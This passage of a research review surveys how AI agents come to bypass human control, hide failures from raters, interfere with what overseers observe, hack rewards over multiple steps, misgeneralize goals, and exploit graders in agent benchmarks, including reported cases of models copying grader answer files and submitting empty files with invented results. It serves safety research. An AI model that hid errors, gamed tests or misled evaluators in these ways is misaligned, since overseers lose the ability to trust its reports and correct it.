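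The other example is about an assistant that offers to fix all the bugs in someone's code. The fix is worth +2 to a novice and −4 to an expert if there are few bugs, +3 and −1 if there are some, and +4 and +2 if there are many. The programmer knows her own skill, and the assistant sees the bugs. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels asks before fixing unless there are many bugs, since the fix then helps novices and experts alike. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, which cuts the share of cases in which it asks from two thirds to one third.

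A slightly better communication channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant has three possible observations. The assistant always asks when it can't send any information, almost never asks when it can send one of two messages, and goes back to always asking when it can report everything.

In all of these cases, information changes the circumstances in which the two players can arrange for the action to go ahead, and the best arrangement may involve the assistant asking more often or less often. These effects don't depend on the person inferring anything from the assistant's request, because Garber and colleagues find the same reversals with a person who makes no such inference.

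The model covers a single round in which asking carries no penalty. If each question took up the engineer's time, the agent would have another reason not to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the related problem of when to use limited human oversight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends an adapted version of the game to many steps and specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee the assistant accepts correction.

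The shared payoff also limits what counts as unsafe here, because the person gains by the model's measure when the assistant bypasses her. She loses only if the payoff leaves out something she cares about, such as keeping control. Garber and colleagues think such omissions are likely in practice, but they leave open how often payoffs like those in their examples occur in real work.

### Feedback based on a partial view

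Developers can't give an agent a person's true payoff directly, so they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. Raters compare pairs of runs, and developers train the agent to produce runs that raters would prefer. Lang and colleagues analyze what happens when raters see only a log of each run.

In the model, the rater looks at each run's log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return. The training system treats her choices as judgments of the runs themselves. If a given run always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the system learns the return she expects, G_obs, instead of the true return, G. Training therefore maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than J, the average of G.

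Alongside the overestimation error E⁺, Lang and colleagues define an underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). On any run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for any policy the averages satisfy

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

Suppose one policy is truly worse than another but looks better. Compared with the better policy, it must have a larger average overestimation error, a smaller average underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues define two failures on this basis:

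- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than a reference policy, and also a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but also a lower true return.

An example of overjustification is a student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next step. The main theorem compares the policy RLHF selects with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. If the selected policy is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of the two failures relative to the optimal one.

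For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Half of all attempts succeed. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages to hide a failure, which then subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

A hidden failure leaves the same log as a run in which the agent stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose the rater considers the two equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so she values that log at −2. A failure she can see is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore improves her rating by 2 while making the true result worse by 1. The averages for the agent's three main options are:

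| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Return as rated (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The policy that hides errors earns the highest score, so training selects it even if it has no intention to mislead. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average.

A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because the agent no longer gains from hiding errors once she believes, with a probability above 5/6, that a silent log conceals a failure. But suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. Stopping leaves a silent log. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values it at −4.4. She correctly values an openly logged attempt at −2.5, so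 training selects the attempt even though stopping is better.

Training pushes the agent to hide errors when the rater sees some results but not others, so the effect doesn't grow steadily as she sees less. If she saw nothing, every run would get the same rating, and training would give the agent no reason to hide errors or to do the work.

A similar gap can arise when the rater sees everything but gives feedback too early. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict how an AI system's advice will affect them later. It notes that Lang and colleagues consider only the value of the interaction itself.

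### When the true reward can be recovered

Part of the problem is that the training system does not account for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues ask whether a system could infer the true return from the rater's choices if it had an exact model of what she would believe after seeing each log.

It can do so if no two different return functions would lead her to make the same choices. Suppose a change to the returns averages out to zero under her beliefs after every possible log. Her choices would then be the same with or without the change, and no amount of feedback could reveal it. If B is the matrix that converts true returns into the returns she expects from each log, and Γ is the matrix that converts rewards for states into returns for runs, the condition for recovery is

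ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

If the overseer can see every nonzero change in return that could come from a reward function, her choices determine the true return up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could greatly favor success with errors suppressed, offset this by penalizing success with normal logging, and still fit her feedback perfectly. The condition holds in a second example, in which the agent installs a Python library and can choose to log more detail than the rater wants.

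In small simulations of four cases, a learner that accounted for what the rater could see found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was also consistent with worse policies. They prove that, when the recovery condition holds, small errors in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return.

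The beliefs are the harder part in practice, because nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model what the rater believes about broader features of a run, such as whether a robot hand really gripped a ball. Recovery is then possible if her beliefs across all possible observations span every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate those beliefs, but have not tested this.

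### Assistants that hide information to help

An assistant that pursues the person's true payoff can behave differently from one that pursues her ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this with another CUDA installation. Logging is off by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns her 1 if CUDA works and loses her 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives her a payoff of 0. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works, and her average payoff is 1/2. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures.

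Yet even an assistant like this sometimes does best by withholding information. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observation if an otherwise equivalent available action would give the person a more informative view. They identify several situations that create an incentive to interfere.

One incentive to hide information arises when the assistant knows something it can't tell the user. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. Every optimal plan in this game involves removing the incompatible versions from the list. The incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send her a message. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages fully solve the problem in practice, because people need time to read them and can misunderstand them.

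If she knows the assistant's rule for filtering the list, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues call such filtering "interference" and not "deception" because a person who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if she is less certain.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant could make one look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use the answer when it schedules later jobs. This benefits her in the long run, but it requires showing her a false choice. If she could tell the assistant her preferences without effort, it would not need to do this.

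Human error creates a further incentive to withhold information, even when neither side has private information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only which setting is better. The person is assumed to make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. She earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because half the time the manual shows her that the values differ by only 1, which makes her more likely to choose the worse setting.

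In a simulated shopping game with five products, the assistant's incentive to hide products from the person depended on how much it knew that she didn't. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding. This had a limit because hiding a product also prevented the person from using what she knew about it.

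### From the models to real agents

The results on bypassing the switch and interfering with observation mostly describe optimal plans, which real agents are unlikely to find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal plan in their game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The more general games of Emmons and colleagues are harder still. The incentives still matter, because deciding to hide something can be easy even when the rest of the task is complicated. The assistant's best response is also easy to compute if the person ignores the fact that the assistant asked.

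A more important limit is that most of these results prove only that certain games exist. They show that giving the overseer more information doesn't always make an agent more deferential, but not how often it makes the agent less deferential.

Agents that fall short of optimal play aren't necessarily easier to correct either. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. Both can see all the blocks, but only the person knows which shape she wants. The robot infers her goal by assuming that she acts as if she were building alone. In their example, if the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does with her next block can stop it from completing that shape. A robot that treats her moves as deliberate signals doesn't have this problem.

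The analysis of ratings rests on weaker assumptions. The theorem about RLHF describes optimal policies, but the equation J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ holds for any policy. If training raises the ratings by more than it improves the work, the difference must come from changes in the rater's errors. This requires only a rater who can be wrong and training that favors higher ratings. It can happen even in short tasks, such as the CUDA example, which lasts three steps. The equation doesn't predict whether the agent will learn to hide bad work before it learns to do better work.

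In experiments, agents have sometimes misled overseers who could not see everything. Lang and Forré cite a 2017 case in which people judged a simulated robot hand from video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. They also cite language models that misled evaluators who had little time or expertise.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents judged mainly on their final results. They add a second model, the monitor, which reads the whole run and is rewarded for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the agent's best policy if an honest policy is truly optimal, the verifier is accurate enough,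 and the expected penalty exceeds what deception gains from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example with even odds, that gain is 1.5, but a smaller penalty would also work because hiding errors raises the rating by only 1 compared with logging them.

Li and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and saw several forms of deception emerge. Their method outperformed the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and it still helped when the monitor was much less capable than the agent. But the monitor had access to the full run, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a monitor that saw only part of it.

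## Training experiments that vary the horizon, the agent's view and the world

Training experiments test whether real learning algorithms act on the incentives that the theorems describe. They also let the experimenter control the cause by choosing what the agent can see, how far ahead its rewards lie and how its world behaves. The clearest results are about the optimization horizon.

### Removing future rewards from training

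Farquhar and colleagues introduced the training method MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent can get a high score only by combining two or more steps. The repair agent that writes itself easy tests is an example.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

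where the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA drops everything inside the expectation and adds an overseer's judgment:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and the approval reward r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. This limits the agent's long plans to those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

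MONA may keep an agent from using good strategies that people don't recognize as good. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it made a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because they expect developers to be able to detect and correct those systems' hacks.

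Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper describes how the method changes the agent's incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram of what influences what and looks for a path of arrows from the action through the quantity to a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action influences the current state, which influences every later state, and each of those states influences a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so the agent has control incentives only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The incentive on approval still matters because the agent gains if it can make a bad action look good to the overseer.

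### Blocking the camera

The theorem is about incentives, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested behavior. Their simplest environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but it ends early if a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can push in both if it first blocks the camera's view with a box.

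Over a full episode, the hack always earns more reward than an honest run. The step penalties total at most 0.5, so even the slowest hack earns at least 1.5, while the fastest honest run earns less than 1.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's best behavior for optimization horizons from 1 step to the full 50. Without approval reward, an agent with a very short horizon fails at the task, because the reward for reaching the hole is too far away to affect its choices. At somewhat longer horizons, it pushes in one box, as intended. At even longer horizons, it blocks the camera. The shift is gradual, because behavior at a given horizon depends on where the agent and the boxes start.

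With perfect approval, an agent that optimized only one step ahead did the task as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizon it mostly succeeded without hacking.

Two variations help separate the optimization horizon from task length. In one, a larger grid lengthened both the honest solution and the hack, and the overall pattern stayed the same. In the other, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Hacking therefore depends on whether the horizon is long enough to cover the hack from setup to payoff. Developers usually don't know how long the shortest hack is, so they can't derive a safe number of steps from this finding.

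Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in this environment, with ten runs per method. Heath (2026) reports the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, based on a check of their published data rather than a new training run. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The difference overstates the effect of the horizon alone, because the MONA agent also received approval based on a policy that already did the task correctly. The calculations without approval are better evidence of that effect, because only the horizon differed.

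MONA's change in incentives was enough to remove a hack the agent had already learned, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping a short-sighted agent from discovering the hack. Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The strongest evidence on the horizon comes from an experiment with a language model, because ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received short programming problems. It first wrote ten tests for each problem, and another copy of the model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a solution and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for long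 code. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the later reward, whereas MONA credited each step only with its own reward.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its "solution" returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent mostly repeated one test and returned a constant.

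Agents given ordinary training earned more reward than agents trained with MONA, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the agents never saw. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some features of the setup limit how far the result generalizes. The prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues added this because the model was already so good at such problems that further training would have taught it little. They acknowledge that the prompt probably affected what the model tried during training. They also designed the task to contain a multi-step hack. Each episode had only two steps, so the experiment shows the effect of passing reward back across one step, while a long software task can have hundreds.

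In a third experiment, on reviewing loan applications, ordinary training again produced a hack that got past a monitor, and MONA did not.

A longer horizon did not always lead to bad behavior. Farquhar and colleagues also built a game in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by sharing their spending limits or hinting at them, and earned more when it worked. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained on one auction at a time did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training problems prevented a stable agreement, because the episodes were much longer and both agents were learning at once.

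### Where a short horizon fails

MONA loses its advantage if the approval depends on what happened after the action. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the first step. The hack came back because the agent learned to steer the frozen copy, even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later self. In the extreme case, where an overseer plays out every action in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, the method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

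Approval based on prediction avoids this problem, but someone has to supply the predictions. Heath trained simple classifiers to provide the approval in Camera Dropbox. The best run showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack. Most of these results come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

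Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the test-writing task, the agent could write code in one step that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which becomes harder as agents become able to do more damage in a single action.

The link between horizon and hacking is strong in these experiments, but it does not always hold. An agent with a short horizon can still carry out a multi-step hack if it sets one up by accident, because the setup happens to earn approval for other reasons. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes another path and ends up with −91.

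### Sharper observations and finer control

There is much less evidence on the agent's view, and it is older. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and studied how the true reward changed as the agents became more capable.

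The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, for example, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks instead stopped the car on the ramp, which let highway traffic flow faster but left the car's passengers stuck.

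Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the agent's observations only in the COVID-19 simulation. The agent sets the level of social distancing and sees test results but not the true number of infections. Its proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. When the researchers increased random testing, which gave the agent a clearer view, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

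The drop plausibly occurred because better data helped the agent impose restrictions before the public saw signs of an outbreak, which is how larger networks hacked this proxy. But a small drop in one simulation with one proxy can't establish a general effect of observation quality.

A limited view does not prevent reward hacking. The driving agents saw only their own cars and the ones directly ahead and behind, but still learned to block the ramp.

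The experimenters varied two other factors in one simulation each. In traffic, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not caused this drop with the same proxy, so different ways of making an agent more capable don't always have the same effect.

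The sudden drops make it hard to measure the effect of an environment assumption. An experiment might find no effect with an agent just below the threshold but a large effect with a slightly larger network. Correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little warning, since it was positive in most cases, including ones with hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. They give scores for three detectors, and each fell below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

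### A right reward and a wrong goal

The experiments described so far all used a flawed reward. An agent trained on a correct reward can also go wrong if the world then changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking because the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

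One of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then placed it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way to it. The reward in training had been consistent with both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line".

Knowing that the world will change doesn't tell us which goal the agent will pursue. Color mattered more than shape in one maze, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more.

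Counting successes can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin that had been moved, an agent often touches the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, so the small difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

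When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can keep the wrong goal when such levels are too rare. Suppose the wrong goal leads to bad behavior in only 1% of training levels, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with that goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can settle on it. The same agent could fail almost everywhere after release if nearly all the new levels are of the rare kind.

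Their remedy is to select training levels by regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets in a level and the most it could get there. A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training would present more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a given margin of the lowest possible, its return is within that margin of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent the problem. The method also requires that developers can create levels that expose the unwanted behavior and reward the agent correctly in them.

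### Longer episodes as a changed world

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a longer episode caused problems although the rules stayed the same. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy any monster that hits the agent. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

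One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps and was then tested on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent had little reason to learn that shields are useful only against monsters. In the test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 200-step episodes collected fewer shields and more apples.

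The agent pursued the wrong goal because the test put it in a situation without monsters, which it had not met in training. The extra steps mattered because they led to that situation. Episode length alone doesn't explain the failure. An agent trained on 100-step episodes also ran for longer in the test than in training, but it had already met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

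The agent had created this new situation itself by destroying the monsters. Shah and colleagues show a similar effect in an agent that never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chops so badly that any improvement earns it more reward. As it improves, it usually cuts down every tree and then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

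### Agents that profit from changing their inputs

Unlike the tree-chopping agent, which loses reward by changing its world, the agents in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gain from doing so. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. For example, if a news service judges its recommendation algorithm by how well it predicts clicks, the algorithm can score better by learning what users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

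The benefit of changing the inputs comes later, so an agent trained with γ = 0 should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1/2 and raises its reward at the next step by 1, so it increases total discounted reward only if γ is above 1/2. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of immediate reward that changes what the agent will face later, and isn't itself unsafe.

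Simple learning algorithms with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0 and the rewards were the same. An agent that had been cooperating was in a better situation at selection time, so it scored higher and was more likely to be copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

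Cooperation also occurred without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0, which makes the agent consider only the next reward. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −1/2. It can therefore value cooperation as highly as defection.

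Given these results, a short horizon offers less assurance than it seems to. Theorem 3.1 covers the objective that training optimizes at each step. If a developer trained several agents with MONA and kept the one that earned the most reward over whole episodes, that selection could again favor multi-step hacks.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Users became more interested in the topics the algorithm showed them, and used the service more or less depending on whether they liked them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the algorithm more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. The mix of users changed faster too, often until only one type remained. The simulation had some change built in, so only the increase is evidence of an effect from population-based training. This increase appeared only among algorithms with an accuracy above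 60%, and less accurate ones changed their users less with population-based training than without it.

To remedy this, the experimenters rotated agents among copies of the environment, so that an agent that improved its situation would leave the benefit to another agent. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

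### Evidence from language models

Goal misgeneralization also occurs in language models, even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. The model asked the right questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. They also describe InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, as having learned to be informative even when the information was harmful.

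Developers now train language models in several stages, and the order may matter. Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents first on one goal and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. When the two goals shared a color or shape, reversing the order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. If language models behave similarly, late safety training might leave earlier goals in place, and these could reappear in unfamiliar situations. This possibility is worth testing, but the experiments used small networks that take an image of a maze as input, so they don't show how often it happens.

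Such a failure can do more harm in a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that even a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Developers can use a second model to score each step of the agent's work, but this may miss a wrong goal if each step looks reasonable. The evidence for the method also comes mainly from mathematics, where a step can be checked on its own.

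The test-writing experiment is the closest of these to auto-induced shift. The tests the model wrote in its first step became part of its input in the second, and ordinary training taught it to make that input easy. Agents that keep notes or rewrite their own instructions have many more ways to shape what they will see later. Developers who choose between versions of an assistant by how long users keep coming back add a form of selection like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. This selection could favor versions that change their users, even if every training step rewarded only the next reply.

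## Tests of language-model agents on longer tasks

In most of the training experiments, a longer optimization horizon led to more reward hacking. Once a model is trained, its users decide how long a task to give it. To test whether task length affects unsafe behavior, researchers have linked short tasks into chains, compared software projects of different sizes, and audited agents that worked for hours.

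### Chains of linked steps

The Reward Hacking Benchmark comes closest to a controlled test of task length. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, with no internet access and 15 minutes per task. The tasks involve building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, or reconstructing a dataset from fragments. An agent can do a single step or a chain of steps, each of which needs the output of the one before. The grader recomputes these outputs and rejects forged ones.

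Software flags exploits by applying fixed rules to the log of each run, even when the agent's answer is correct. In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission "given time constraints". Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits.

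Each model attempted five chains at each length from one to seven steps. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four steps. They jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then leveled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth step. In the first four steps, agents can check their own work, for instance by counting rows or comparing a file with the required format. The fifth step is the first where the grader uses something the agent can't see or measure, such as a hidden part of the dataset or log records held back for the test. Chains include such a step only once they reach five steps, so length and hidden checks change together. The jump is therefore at least partly due to what the agent can observe. The leveling-off also counts against a simple length effect, since cheating would then keep rising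 as each extra step added another opportunity to cheat.

Chain length may still matter somewhat. Thaman also built chains of much smaller tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, whose answers an agent can work out exactly. Exploit rates rose with length in these chains too, but averaged only 2.3% at length 5.

These results come from few observations. Each of the 13 models ran five chains at each length, which makes 65 chains per length, so 8.1% is about five chains. Thaman gives confidence intervals for the benchmark's other main comparisons but not for this one. A cleaner experiment would put the hidden check at the second step in some chains, or compare the fifth step on its own with the same step at the end of a chain.

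### Other contrasts in the same benchmark

Thaman also varied the difficulty of the tasks and the security of the environment, and compared two closely related models. The difficulty averages in this table are calculated from the 13 models' separate rates.

| What differed | Exploit rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks instead of standard ones | 4.6% → 9.2% | +4.6 points |
| Hardened environment instead of an ordinary one | 6.5% → 0.8% | −5.7 points |
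| DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% → 13.9% | +13.3 points |

The hard tasks have two to ten times as much data as the standard tasks, more decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. Every model's exploit rate was higher on the hard tasks, with increases ranging from 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.4 points for R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, and neither model's increase is large enough to be statistically significant on its own.

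The hard tasks are also longer, with a median honest solution of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard tasks. Thaman's explanation is that agents take a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest solution. Copying an answer file takes two calls however long the honest solution is, so anything that adds honest work, including length, makes the shortcut more attractive. But the hard tasks also have more hidden checks, which confounds this comparison as it does the one for the chains.

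Thaman hardened the environment by moving the grader's files out of reach, randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and protecting the grading code. Each measure alone cut the exploit rate by 20% to 42%, and all four together cut it by 88%. Agents still completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%). Much of the drop in exploits probably occurred because agents had fewer chances to cheat, since they could no longer open some of the files they might have copied from. The original environment was not unusually weak, as Thaman modeled it on common public tests such as SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software and can read the folder that holds the test files.

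The largest difference is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals are consistent with roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, each in about 275 scored steps and chains, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is observational, and the models differ in all of their later training. Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

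### Larger programs

Even a chain of seven steps is short compared with a real software project. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires such combinations to work. The measure is the share of visible tests the program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes:

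Δ = s_val − s_test

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every program size, but the gap grew as programs got larger. The often-quoted figure describes the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. That percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points over the full range of sizes.

Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The roughly 2,000 runs covered only 30 programs, so the effective sample size is closer to 30. Programming language also varies with size, since most programs under 10,000 lines are in Python and none with 25,000 lines or more are.

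### Cheating or unfinished work

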